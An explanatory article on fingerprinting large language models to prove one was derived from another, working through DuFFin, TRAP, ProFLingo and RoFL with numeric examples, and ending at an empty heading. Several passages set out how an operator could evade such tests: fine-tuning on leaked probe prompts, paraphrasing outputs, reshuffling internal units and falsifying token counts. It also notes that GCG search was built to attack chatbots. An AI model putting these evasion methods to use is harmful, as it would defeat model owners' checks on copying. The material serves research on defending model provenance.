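# Fingerprinting large language models to verify ownership: secret keys, extractors and distance thresholds

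## What ownership verification tests and what it assumes

Ownership verification for large language models tests whether a developer built one model from another. The owner of a model compares it with one that someone else has published or sells access to, and looks for similarities that two separately trained models would be unlikely to share. Fingerprinting is a form of verification that relies on traits that ordinary training leaves in a model, so the owner does not have to add anything before release. Owners want such tests because training a large model takes an enormous amount of computing, while copying the finished file takes very little, and some further training can make the copy look like new work.

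A case from March 2026 has most of the elements of an ownership dispute. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, launched a programming model named Composer 2 without mentioning that it had started from Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released for others to download and build on. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that users spotted references to Kimi and pressed Cursor until it confirmed the link. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits the discovery to Kimi employees who had examined the model. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss". Cursor had a commercial licence through its hosting partner Fireworks, so Composer 2 was derived from Kimi K2.5 but not stolen.

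Suppose instead that no name had leaked and Cursor had denied that Composer 2 descended from Moonshot AI's model. Moonshot would have had full access to its own model but could have used Composer 2 only as a service inside Cursor's product. Fingerprinting researchers study whether a developer in that position could show the descent. The answer depends on what counts as descent and on what the tester can see.

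### Weights, tokens and the ways to alter a model

A language model consists of a network design and a very large set of numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them little by little. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active at a time, according to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). A model is open-weight if its developer publishes its weights.

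The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, write the last step of the computation as

p(next token | text so far) = softmax(W·h + b)

Here h stands for the activations, the intermediate values the network has computed from the text so far, and W and b are weights of the final layer. The sum W·h + b gives one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, which yields probabilities. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The service then samples a token according to these probabilities or always picks the most likely one, and many services return only the resulting text. A person who sees one output token therefore learns very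 little about the logits or probabilities that produced it.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of data. Cursor fine-tuned Kimi K2.5 heavily. It continued the model's pretraining on a mix of data dominated by code, then applied reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights by rewarding good solutions to coding tasks. Quantization stores each weight with less precision, for instance in 8 bits instead of 32. Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one. Distillation trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher" model.

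Fine-tuning, quantization and merging all start from an existing model's weights, but in distillation a student model can start from random weights and learn only from the teacher's answers. An operator can also change a model's behavior without changing its weights, by putting standing instructions (a system prompt) before every user's message, making token selection more or less random, or supplying documents from a database.

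### The general scheme

Yan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *DuFFin*, a complete fingerprinting scheme, put the common structure into two formulas. With the names written out, and with the threshold that they treat as an optional addition, it looks like this:

f = E(K, model)

d = F(f_protected, f_suspect)

verdict: "derived" if d < τ

The protected model is the owner's, and the suspect model is the one under test. The secret key K is the set of prompts or questions the owner puts to both models, kept private so that nobody can prepare for them. The extractor E turns each model's responses into a fingerprint f. F measures the distance d between the two fingerprints, and τ is the threshold for that distance. Some researchers compute a similarity score instead, where a higher value means the fingerprints are closer. A direct comparison of weights needs no prompts, and therefore no K. In schemes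 that use prompts, the owner may fix the expected answers in advance (a targeted fingerprint) or simply compare the two models' answers (an untargeted one).

A toy example shows how such a scheme goes wrong. Let K be ten multiple-choice questions, let E record a model's ten answer letters, and let d be the number of questions on which the suspect model's letter differs from the protected model's. Suppose we test five suspect models whose origins are known.

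| Suspect | True origin | d | Verdict at τ = 3 | Verdict at τ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | quantized copy | 1 | derived | derived |
| B | heavily fine-tuned copy | 5 | independent (wrong) | derived |
| C | independent | 4 | independent | derived (wrong) |
| D | independent | 7 | independent | independent |
| E | independent | 8 | independent | independent |

At a threshold of 3, the tester misses B, which is a false negative. The true positive rate, the share of derived models that the tester flags, is 1/2, and the false positive rate, the share of independent models that it flags, is 0/3. Raising the threshold to 6 flags B but also flags C, which is independent, so the true positive rate rises to 2/2 and the false positive rate to 1/3. No threshold classifies all five models correctly, because C is closer to the protected model than B is.

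AUC (area under the curve) measures how well the distances separate derived models from independent ones, without setting a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen derived model is closer to the protected model than a randomly chosen independent one. Here, the derived models A and B and the independent models C, D and E form six pairs. A is closer than C, D and E, while B is closer than D and E but not C, so the derived model is closer in five of the six pairs and the AUC is about 0.83. Perfect separation would give 1, and random guessing would give 0.5 on average.

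A scheme with a high AUC can still miss many related pairs when the threshold is set to keep false positives low. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) tested a scheme that uses multiple-choice questions. On 770 pairs of models, its AUC was 0.967. With the threshold set so that 1% of the unrelated pairs were classified as related, the scheme detected 87.8% of the related pairs, missing about one in eight.

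### Rival meanings of "derived"

Researchers disagree about which suspect models count as derived, although the toy example was built as if they agreed. Some of these disagreements would reverse a verdict.

In *SoK*, a survey with a benchmark of 149 model instances, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) count a model as derived if it inherits a substantial portion of another model's weights, and its behaviour along with them, but they don't put a number on "substantial". Composer 2 shows why a number would be hard to choose. eWeek reports a Cursor executive's estimate that about a quarter of the computing behind the final model went into the base, Kimi K2.5, while The Decoder reports it as a quarter of the pretraining. Both versions measure effort rather than how much of Kimi K2.5 survives in the weights. Cursor mentions adding some layers, trained from scratch, to speed up the output, but the main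 network began as Kimi's, so Composer 2 looks like a clear case of a derived model by the inheritance standard.

Yan and colleagues define a "pirated" model as one derived from the protected model without authorisation, by fine-tuning, quantization or training on human preferences. We cannot tell from the distance between fingerprints whether a licence exists. Composer 2 could match Kimi K2.5 perfectly and still not be pirated if its developer had permission.

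*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests the null hypothesis that two models' weights are independent random variables. It treats only the initialization, the weights each model started from, as random. Two models with separate random initializations therefore count as independent even if they learned from the same data or one learned from the other's outputs. Two models fine-tuned from a common ancestor count as dependent, although neither comes from the other. Because independence is also symmetric, rejecting the null hypothesis points to shared ancestry but does not show whether one model was derived from the other or, if so, which one.

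The question of what counts as a derived model is hardest for distillation. A firm might send a protected model millions of questions and train a new network on the answers. The new model would count as independent under the tests of Zhu and colleagues, and it would not count as derived under the inheritance standard either, because the firm never obtained the original weights. An owner whose terms of use forbid training on outputs would disagree.

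In practice, distilled models are often harder to classify, because the student also tends to start from an existing model's weights. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B started from a Qwen model and learned from DeepSeek's R1. Shao and colleagues classify it under Qwen2.5-14B, in line with their definition, but its behaviour can carry traces of both. *TokenPrint* (2026), which builds a fingerprint from the tokens that models favour, compares five R1-distilled models with 33 candidate relatives. The documented starting model ranked first for one of the five and second for the other four. For the 14B student, the closest match was the 32B student of the same teacher, with a similarity of 0.47, against 0.46 for its own starting model. A gap of 0.01 is too small to rely on, but it suggests that behavioural fingerprints can reflect a shared teacher as well as shared weights.

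Audits of commercial APIs (the interfaces through which programs send prompts to a hosted model) often use a looser standard. In *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, Chen (2026) labelled two endpoints "same" if their names in a public catalogue put them in one model family, but says that such a label proves nothing about descent. Chen then compared how many tokens each endpoint reported for the same 30 texts. The score is the share of texts on which the two counts differ by the same fixed amount, and the threshold was 0.725. Two Qwen 3.8 models scored only 0.54 and two DeepSeek V4 models 0.43, so both pairs were classed as unrelated despite their shared family names. These results are errors if the test is meant to identify product families. If it is meant to identify shared weights, the labels can't show whether the results are wrong, since a company may train two sizes of a model separately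 and sell them under one name.

*KBF* (2026) addresses the narrower question of whether an endpoint serves exactly the model advertised. A customer who pays for one model and gets a fine-tuned variant has grounds to complain, so here a derivative should count as different. The comparison includes a rival method whose similarity threshold had to be changed for this test, because its developers had set it using pairs of base models and derivatives.

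| Relation between two models | Shao and colleagues: inherited weights | Zhu and colleagues: separate random starts | Chen: family name | *KBF*: exact model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned copy sold under a new name | derived | not independent | probably "different" | different |
| Fresh network trained on the other's answers | not derived | independent | depends on the name | different |
| Two fine-tuned versions of one ancestor | neither derives from the other | not independent | depends on the names | different |
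| Two sizes of one product, trained separately | not derived | independent | "same" | different |

Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5 belong in the top row. A tester who uses a scheme from one column to settle a dispute about another could reach the wrong verdict even if the measurement is correct.

### What the tester can see

The owner normally has the protected model in full, including its weights, but access to the suspect model varies. If the suspect is open-weight, the tester has white-box access and can read its weights and observe its activations. A model behind a paid service, such as Composer 2, allows only black-box access, which means the tester can only send prompts and read the responses.

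When Shao and colleagues ran eight methods on their benchmark, the two that compared weights directly reached AUCs of 0.994 and 0.995, while the best of four black-box methods reached only 0.712. Zhang and colleagues later reached 0.967 using only text responses, so black-box methods have probably improved a lot, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because the studies used different sets of models.

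The term "black-box" covers different levels of access. Yan and colleagues use it for a setting in which the tester receives the suspect model's logits as well as its text, although they also test a version without logits. Zhang and colleagues need only text from the suspect, plus logits from the source model, which the tester controls. Anyone planning to test a real service needs to check which outputs a method requires, because many services return no logits or probabilities.

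A tester can partly make up for missing probabilities by sending the same prompt many times and counting the outputs. *TokenPrint* did this for DeepSeek-V3, whose API gave no probabilities. The researchers drew 24 first tokens per probe and used their frequencies. These estimates are coarse, since a token with a true probability of 1% has a 79% chance (0.99 to the power of 24) of never appearing in 24 draws, and a token that appears once gets an estimated probability of 4%. The API also wrapped every prompt in a chat template, the fixed text that marks where a user's turn begins and ends, so the researchers had to extract the fingerprints of 13 local models again with their own chat templates to keep the comparison fair.

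Even a test that needs little data may not get it. Chen needed only token counts, but had to exclude 6 of the 12 pairs in the final test because endpoints hit rate limits, rejected the account's settings or omitted the counts. Chen recorded those pairs as "uninformative". Scoring them as zero similarity would have treated missing data as evidence that the two models were unrelated.

Ownership verification assumes that the owner already has a suspect model. Shao and colleagues do not address how to find suspects, and assume that the owner has noticed something, such as similar performance or the same parameter count.

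### What the other side may do

The mildest assumption about the suspect model's operator is that they don't know about the test and run the model as usual. Normal operation can still disturb a fingerprint, even with no intent to deceive. Cursor says the prompt that reaches Composer 2 contains a system message, a description of the available tools, information on recent files and the user's earlier messages. A secret question typed into the product would reach the model along with all this text, while the owner would probably have asked the protected model the same question on its own. Temperature settings and retrieved documents add further differences.

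Zhang and colleagues also allow the operator to know how the scheme works, as long as the specific probes stay secret. They assume that the operator does not filter the probes or alter the answers. Chen makes a similar assumption and acknowledges that the method depends heavily on it, since a dishonest reseller could rewrite the token counts before passing them on.

An operator who is actively trying to escape detection is much harder to catch, even for a tester who can read the weights. Zhu and colleagues treat this as a separate problem. Their exact p-values (the probability of a match at least this close if the two models were independent) work as long as nobody has reshuffled the suspect's internal units. Consistent reshuffling hides the match from the exact tests without changing the model's output. They therefore offer a second test that withstands such changes, but they can check its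 p-value only by experiment. An owner who expects evasion should not rely on a success rate measured against unsuspecting operators.

Ownership verification also assumes that the accuser is honest. The threat model of Shao and colleagues has a dishonest copier and an owner who wants to know the truth. But an owner who chooses the questions, extractor and threshold in private could choose them so that an innocent competitor fails. The exact test of Zhu and colleagues requires no trust in whoever supplied the suspect model, but it relies on assumptions about how the accuser's own model was created. An outside judge would have to check those assumptions or take the accuser's word.

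### Fingerprints and watermarks

If Moonshot AI wanted a guarantee, it could have watermarked Kimi K2.5 by planting a mark in it before release. Xu and colleagues describe watermarking as changing the model with an embedding function, M_marked = F_embed(M, f), and later recovering the mark from a suspect model with a second function, F_extract. The mark may be in the weights, or it may be a particular odd answer that the model is trained to give to a secret prompt. Fingerprinting has no embedding step, so the owner relies on whatever traits training happened to leave in the model.

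Shao and colleagues write that watermarking a model can make it worse, requires extra computing, and comes too late for models already released. In text watermarking, by contrast, the developer biases the choice of tokens so that a detector can later recognise a passage as machine-written. This helps to trace the passage but is not meant to show whose weights a rival is running.

Researchers disagree about where to draw the line between fingerprints and watermarks. Many who train a secret prompt and answer into a model call the result a fingerprint, but Shao and colleagues classify such methods as watermarks, and Yan and colleagues likewise treat planted triggers as invasive watermarks. Xu and colleagues observe that "fingerprinting" used to mean only methods that leave the model unchanged, but that usage has changed. They use the term for both these "intrinsic" methods and "invasive" ones,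 because both serve to attribute a model.

The dispute is over what to call a "fingerprint", since all sides agree on how the methods work. The choice matters because people associate the word with properties that only some methods have. The claim that fingerprinting leaves a model's quality untouched holds only for intrinsic fingerprints, which an owner can find in a model that nobody has marked. Planted and intrinsic fingerprints also differ as evidence. An unrelated model is unlikely to give a bizarre answer that the owner planted, but a natural similarity means little until the tester has measured how similar unrelated models are. It is therefore safer to call the planted kind a "trained-in fingerprint" and reserve "fingerprint" on its own for the intrinsic kind.

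## One complete scheme from secret key to distance

In DuFFin, Yan and colleagues apply the general scheme twice, once to compare two models' written responses to a set of prompts and once to compare the models' answers to a set of multiple-choice questions. Each comparison has its own key, extractor and distance, and the owner combines the two distances into one number.

### From a prompt to a vector

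Yan and colleagues use ordinary questions and requests as prompts. They call these "triggers", though the word usually means an odd phrase planted in a model. They collected several hundred from public datasets of mathematics problems, commonsense questions and harmful requests. They expected responses on these subjects to reveal a model's origin, because developers use different data and methods to train models in safety and reasoning.

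The owner sends each trigger to both models and writes each result as a line of text containing the response followed by its mean entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a model's probability is spread across the possible next tokens, and is calculated as −Σ p·ln p over the vocabulary. In the earlier three-token example, with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the entropy is about 0.83. It would be 0 if one token had all the probability and 1.10 if all three were equally likely. The owner averages the entropy over every token in the response, or leaves it out if the service returns no logits.

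Yan and colleagues then turn the line into a vector, a long list of numbers, using a text encoder called T5. They use a version with about 220 million weights and average the vectors in its last layer to get a single vector for the line. A model's fingerprint is the collection of these averages, one per trigger.

One set of sample responses in DuFFin's appendix suggests why comparing the raw text, though simpler, could fail. The trigger asks what Sarah earns in an eight-hour day if she makes five times Connor's hourly wage of 7.20. All three models reach 288. The protected Qwen model and an unrelated fine-tuned Mistral model both explain their working in full sentences, while a fine-tuned copy of the Qwen model writes two lines of arithmetic, so judging by length and wording would pair the protected model with the Mistral model instead of its own copy.

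### Training the extractor

Yan and colleagues therefore train T5 to ignore differences that fine-tuning tends to introduce. They use contrastive training, which adjusts an encoder until examples that belong together have similar vectors and other examples do not. They used 27 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, with nine derived from each of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. For each protected model, the positive examples are its own derivatives and the negative examples are models from other families.

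For every combination of protected model, derived model and trigger, the training tries to increase

log [ exp(f·f⁺ / t) / Σ exp(f·f⁻ / t) ]

Here f is the protected model's vector for that trigger, f⁺ is the derived model's and f⁻ is an independent model's. The sum runs over all the independent models, and t is a constant called the temperature. The dot product f·f⁺ multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results, so it is large when the vectors point the same way.

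Suppose the dot product is 0.96 for the derived model and 0.60 and 0.50 for two independent ones. With t = 0.04, the three exponents are 24, 15 and 12.5, and the expression comes to about 8.92. Without the more distant independent model it would be 9.00, so that model has little effect. Training therefore works mainly on separating the protected model from the independent model that is hardest to tell apart from it. Yan and colleagues used 0.04 for some groups of models and 0.004 for others. At 0.004, the more distant model would contribute about one part in 70 billion to the sum.

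The usual contrastive objective also includes the derived pair in the denominator, so the training signal weakens once a pair is clearly separated. DuFFin's version, as printed, omits that term and so keeps rewarding a wider gap.

Yan and colleagues split the 27 derivatives into three groups, trained the extractor on two and tested it on the third, then repeated this with each group as the test set, so that the extractor was never tested on models it had trained on. Training takes about half an hour on two graphics cards, but known derivatives are harder to obtain. The owner of a newly released model may have none and would have to hope that an extractor trained on other families still works.

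Once training is finished, the distance between two models is the negative mean cosine similarity of their vectors:

d_T = −(1/|X|) Σ cos(f_protected(x), f_suspect(x))

X is the set of triggers and |X| is the number of triggers. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it depends only on the angle between them. The vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) both have length 1, so their cosine similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. Two identical fingerprints give a d_T of −1, the smallest possible value.

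### Answers as a fingerprint

The multiple-choice half of DuFFin requires no training. Yan and colleagues took most of the questions from MMLU-Pro, a public test covering 14 fields from biology to law. The extractor records the letter the model chooses for each question, and the string of letters is the fingerprint. The distance d_K is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings differ. They also tried Jaccard similarity and edit distance, but Hamming distance did slightly better on two of the three model families.

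The appendix has three sample questions with answers from the protected Llama model, a fine-tuned copy of it and a fine-tuned Mistral model:

| Question | Llama 3.1 | Llama derivative | Mistral derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which process plays no part in morphogenesis? | G | G | G |
| What are the key components of a CPU? | I | I | A |
| Which disease is not X-linked? | H | H | D |

The Hamming distance from Llama 3.1 is 0 for its derivative and 2 for the Mistral model. The question on morphogenesis adds nothing to either distance because all three models agree on it.

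Yan and colleagues assume that developers train on different text, so their models know different things, and that a copier's fine-tuning is too limited to change what a model knows across many fields. Both assumptions are reasonable for the models they tested, most of which have 7 or 8 billion weights. The first becomes less reliable as models improve, because accurate models give the same correct answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports MMLU-Pro scores of 84.0% for R1 and 78.0% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two models with those scores must both be right on at least 84 + 78 − 100 = 62% of the questions, so they would differ on at most 38%, even if they were unrelated.

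An owner could try to get around this by keeping only questions that the models answer wrongly, but unrelated models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. With three wrong options per question, models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 agreed 99.87% of the time, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. An undisclosed relationship might explain that pair, but the paper also found that more accurate models generally agree more on their errors.

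Shared training data could have a similar effect. *TokenPrint* reports a similarity score of 0.48 for models trained independently on identical data, against 0.39 for models fine-tuned from a shared base. Correcting for vocabulary differences reduced the scores to 0.35 and 0.33. That fingerprint uses a model's favoured tokens rather than its multiple-choice answers, so the result may not carry over to DuFFin. But it is a reason to doubt that models answer differently because they have separate weights, and not just because they were trained on different data.

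### Combining the distances

The full scheme adds the two distances with a weight on each:

d = α·d_T + β·d_K

The two terms are on very different scales, because cosine similarity is at most 1 and a Hamming distance over 280 questions can reach 280. The following example uses invented numbers, with weights of 0.8 for the triggers and 0.2 for the answers.

| | Derived model | Independent model |
|---|---|---|
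| Mean cosine similarity | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| d_T | −0.85 | −0.55 |
| Answers that differ, out of 280 | 70 | 154 |
| Share of answers that differ | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| d, using the share | −0.63 | −0.33 |
| d, using the raw count | 13.32 | 30.36 |

With the share of differing answers, the derived model is closer by 0.30, of which the triggers contribute 0.24 and the answers 0.06. With the raw count, the gap is 17.04, and the triggers still contribute only 0.24. The whole difference in cosine similarity then adds only as much to the gap as 1.2 differing answers out of 280, so the owner could skip the triggers with little effect on the gap.

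Using the share instead of the raw count sometimes changes the verdict. Suppose fine-tuning has altered the derived model's knowledge so much that it differs from the protected model on 168 questions instead of 70. With the raw count, its distance is 32.92, which makes it look less related than the independent model at 30.36. With the share, its distance is −0.56, well below the independent model's −0.33.

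Yan and colleagues probably did rescale the count, judging by how much the weights affect their results. They chose the weights by grid search, which means trying several combinations and keeping the best. Their choice was α = 0.2 and β = 0.8, which according to the formula would favour the multiple-choice answers. However, the scores they list for α = 0 and β = 1 are identical to the trigger-only scores elsewhere in the paper. The labels seem to be the wrong way round, and this table corrects them:

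| Weight on triggers | Weight on answers | AUC, Llama 3.1 | AUC, Qwen 2.5 | AUC, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Adding the triggers raised the Mistral score from 0.89 to 0.99. Such a rise would have been unlikely if the answers had been entered as a raw count, because the triggers could then have done little more than break ties.

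The grid search maximised AUC on the same three protected models used for the main results, so the scores in the bottom row are somewhat inflated. Another part of the appendix describes adding the distances without weights, which ranks models the same way as equal weights. In the paper's abstract, Yan and colleagues first claimed AUCs above 0.95, then more than 0.99 in the version published in March 2026. The earlier figure is consistent with equal weights and the later one with tuned weights, so tuning may explain the improvement. The gain is at most 0.03, and DuFFin would look strong on these models without it.

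### Scores against known models

Yan and colleagues tested DuFFin on 32 suspect models. Of these, 27 were the derivatives, which included quantized copies, models trained on human preferences and models fine-tuned for medicine, finance and code. The other five were for tests on protected models that had not been used to build the scheme. The AUC was 0.99 for Llama 3.1 and Mistral, and 1.00 for Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2, the last of which was new to the extractor.

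Either half of the scheme could fail badly when used alone. When there is only one derived model, the AUC is the share of independent models that are farther from the protected model than the derived model is. The triggers alone scored 0.29 on one Llama derivative. The answers alone scored 0.10 on a Mistral derivative fine-tuned for code, so about nine in ten independent models were closer to Mistral than the derivative was. A second table appears to list the trigger and answer scores in the opposite order, which leaves some doubt about which half failed in each case.

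The complete scheme scored 1.00 on the same Mistral derivative, although its two components scored only 0.10 and 0.79. A weighted sum of the two distances can place the derivative closer than a given independent model only if at least one of the distances does so, which can happen for at most 0.10 + 0.79 = 0.89 of the independent models. A combined score of 1.00 is therefore impossible if all three scores come from the same set of independent models.

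The sets of independent models probably differed, so the jump from 0.10 to 1.00 partly reflects a change in the models used for comparison. Yan and colleagues could test the triggers only on models held out from training, but they tested the answers on every suspect model. They also report an AUC of 0.88 for a derivative that ranked second, which implies that one of about eight independent models was closer. With eight independent models and no ties, the AUC can change only in steps of 0.125, so component scores such as 0.96 must come from larger sets.

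One test group would also supply about eight models unrelated to the protected one. If Llama is the protected model, these are Qwen, Mistral and three derivatives of each. Because they come from only two families, the test checks whether a fine-tuned Llama resembles Llama more than it resembles Qwen or Mistral, which is much easier than telling it apart from hundreds of unrelated models. Even if the eight were a random sample, a perfect result would be weak evidence that false accusations are rare. If the true false positive rate were 31%, a tester would still see no false alarms among eight independent models about 5% of the time, since 0.69 to the power of 8 is about 0.05.

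Zeng, Chen and Wu (2026), in *Beyond QA Matching*, measured how much the results depend on which models the parent is compared with. Their fingerprint also uses multiple-choice questions, but it tracks how the probabilities of the four answer letters shift when the wording changes. It separated a model's documented parent from models in other families with an AUC of 1.00, but the AUC fell to 0.897 against other members of the same family. An owner whose model has many published relatives would face the harder task when trying to establish which of them the suspect came from.

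*SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compares fingerprinting methods on the larger benchmark that Shao and colleagues built, but does not include DuFFin. The two black-box methods in that comparison that learn from labelled examples, as DuFFin's extractor does, reached AUCs of only 0.632 and 0.806. DuFFin might do better, but its near-perfect scores on much smaller sets are no reason to expect similar scores on this benchmark.

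Yan and colleagues also set no threshold in their main results, which they report as AUCs. An owner with a single suspect and a distance of −0.58 would still have to decide whether that is low enough to justify an accusation.

### Edited text, missing logits and leaked prompts

Yan and colleagues tried between 10 and 600 triggers, and longer keys generally improved the trigger half. The number of multiple-choice questions mattered less. They tested from one to 30 questions per field, or 14 to 420 in total, and got the best results with 280. An owner can therefore run the multiple-choice test with a few hundred short queries.

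They also tested what happens when someone interferes with the text, withholds the logits or knows part of the key:

| Condition | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full scheme | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Full scheme, paraphrased text | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Full scheme, no entropy | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Triggers alone | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Triggers alone, 5% poisoned | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
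| Triggers alone, 10% poisoned | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Triggers alone, 30% poisoned | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

For the paraphrasing test, GPT-3.5-Turbo reworded the models' responses to the triggers, and GPT-4o reworded the multiple-choice questions but not the options. The losses look modest, but Yan and colleagues had also used GPT-3.5-Turbo to reword the responses in the training data, so the extractor had already learned from text in its style. An operator who used a different paraphraser might do more damage, but we can't tell from this experiment how much.

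The test without entropy is closer to what an owner would face with a commercial service. Only Llama lost accuracy, and its AUC of 0.93 is still high. Mistral's rise from 0.99 to 1.00 is too small to suggest that leaving out the entropy helps.

For the poisoned triggers, Yan and colleagues assumed that an attacker had obtained part of the key and fine-tuned the stolen model to answer the leaked triggers with a fixed refusal or a toxic reply. Because d_T is an average, the triggers that did not leak still count as before. In the invented example used earlier, the derived model had a mean cosine similarity of 0.85 and the independent model 0.55. If poisoned triggers score 0.10, poisoning 30% of the triggers lowers the derived model's average to 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.625, which is still above the independent model's 0.55. Poisoning 40% would make the two averages equal.

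Mistral and Qwen held up well even with 30% poisoned. Llama fell to 0.60, but the triggers had scored only 0.71 on it before any leak. Yan and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with the multiple-choice questions, although the full scheme relies on them to make up for the weak triggers on Llama. They took both keys from public datasets, so an attacker who knows the method could fine-tune on those datasets without finding out which items the owner chose. They acknowledge that a fixed key is open to targeted erasure and leave changing keys to future work.

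The results on ordinary fine-tuning are more reassuring. Yan and colleagues calculated the L2 norm of the weight changes (the square root of the sum of their squares) for six derivatives. It ranged from 3.18 to about 3,495, and the full scheme scored 1.00 on all six. The lowest score from either half of the scheme alone, 0.63, came from the derivative with the smallest change. Among these models, the size of the weight change poorly predicted how much the answers changed.

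### The R1 student as a test of distillation

Yan and colleagues also present DuFFin as resistant to distillation because it matched DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B to Qwen2.5-14B with an AUC of 1.00. But *DeepSeek-R1* confirms that DeepSeek made this student by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B for two to three passes over 800,000 training samples. In a real test of distillation, the protected model would be the teacher, here R1, and the student would start from unrelated weights. The result is evidence that DuFFin can detect inherited weights after heavy fine-tuning, but not that it can detect a rival's model that has only copied the protected model's answers.

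The comparison was also small, as Yan and colleagues list only two independent models for this test, R1-Distill-Llama-8B and the older Llama-2-13b-chat. If the right model was compared with only those two, a random ordering would have put it first one time in three.

R1-Distill-Llama-8B is the more interesting comparison, because DeepSeek fine-tuned it on the same 800,000 samples but started from Llama-3.1-8B. If the answers mainly reflected the teacher, the two students should have been about equally close to Qwen2.5-14B. The Qwen student was closer in all 14 fields, which suggests that the starting weights mattered more than the teacher. But the Llama student is also much smaller and probably gets more questions wrong, which would make its answers differ more from Qwen2.5-14B's whatever base it started from. A 14-billion-parameter student of R1 built on a different base would have been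 a better comparison.

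## Choosing prompts with expected answers as the key

DuFFin's key holds only questions, and the owner doesn't mind what the answers are as long as the two models can be compared on them. In a targeted fingerprint, the key also holds an answer for each prompt, one that the protected model gives and an unrelated model should not. The owner sends the prompts to the suspect model and counts how many of the recorded answers come back:

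matchᵢ = 1 if s(rᵢ, tᵢ) ≥ θ, otherwise 0

score = (match₁ + … + matchₙ) / n

verdict: "derived" if score ≥ ζ

Here tᵢ is the recorded answer to prompt i, rᵢ is the suspect model's reply, and s measures how well the two agree. The threshold θ is the score a reply needs to count as a match, and ζ is the share of replies that must match for a verdict. With 20 prompts and ζ = 0.4, for example, the suspect has to match eight. Because s measures similarity, 1 − s serves as the distance d in the general scheme.

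An owner can get pairs of prompts and expected answers by searching for prompts that already draw a distinctive answer from the finished model, or by training the pairs into the model before release.

### Searching for prompts

Most of the search methods rely on greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which was developed for attacking chatbots. The owner attaches meaningless tokens to a prompt and picks the answer the model should give. The model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the output, suggest which token swaps might make that answer more likely. The search tries a batch of swaps, keeps the best and repeats. As *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) points out, the owner therefore needs white-box access to the protected model, but only black-box access to the suspect.

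*TRAP* (2024) applies the search to requests for a random number. It adds tokens to the end of the request that make the protected model give an expected answer, such as 314, while other models should give different numbers. Losing this effect after fine-tuning doesn't matter for TRAP's purpose, which is to check whether a service runs one exact model, but it matters a great deal to an owner looking for derivatives. In *MERGEPRINT*, Yamabe, Waseda and colleagues (2024) tried TRAP on modified copies of a model and found that the expected answer appeared 79% of the time after quantization and never after fine-tuning.

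Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProFLingo*, looked for prompts that would also work on fine-tuned copies. For each of 50 commonsense questions, they searched for a 32-token gibberish prefix that made the protected model give a particular wrong answer, such as that the sun rises in the north. A prefix that just repeated the false claim would mislead many unrelated models, so they allowed only fragments of words and banned the target answer's keywords. The search needed 8 rounds to make the model say that the sun rises in the north under both of the chat templates they used, and 30 to make it say that bees produce tomato sauce.

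In ProFLingo, a person decides whether a reply matches the expected answer. "North." counts, but "The sun rises over the Atlantic Ocean to the north" does not, and another judge might reasonably disagree about the second. Jin and colleagues found that eight models fine-tuned from Llama-2-7b gave between 12% and 58% of the expected answers, while eight unrelated models gave at most 4%. Models fine-tuned from Mistral-7B-v0.1 gave 14% to 32%, compared with at most 2% for unrelated models. A threshold ζ of 0.1 separates the fine-tuned models from the unrelated ones in both cases, though Jin and colleagues call that value arbitrary.

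Mistral-7B-v0.2, which the researchers describe as trained separately by the same company as the original model, gave 70% of the expected answers, more than twice as many as any fine-tuned copy. They attribute this to similar data, design and training, and argue that no outsider could train a model that close to the original. That is a fair defence when the suspect model comes from another company, but the result means that a high score can come from these similarities as well as from shared weights.

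*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) describes RoFL, in which the expected answer comes from the model rather than the owner. The owner feeds the model a random string of tokens and records its reply. A search then adjusts the string until the original model and several fine-tuned copies made for the purpose all give that reply, so the owner knows each prompt still works after at least some fine-tuning.

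### Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting

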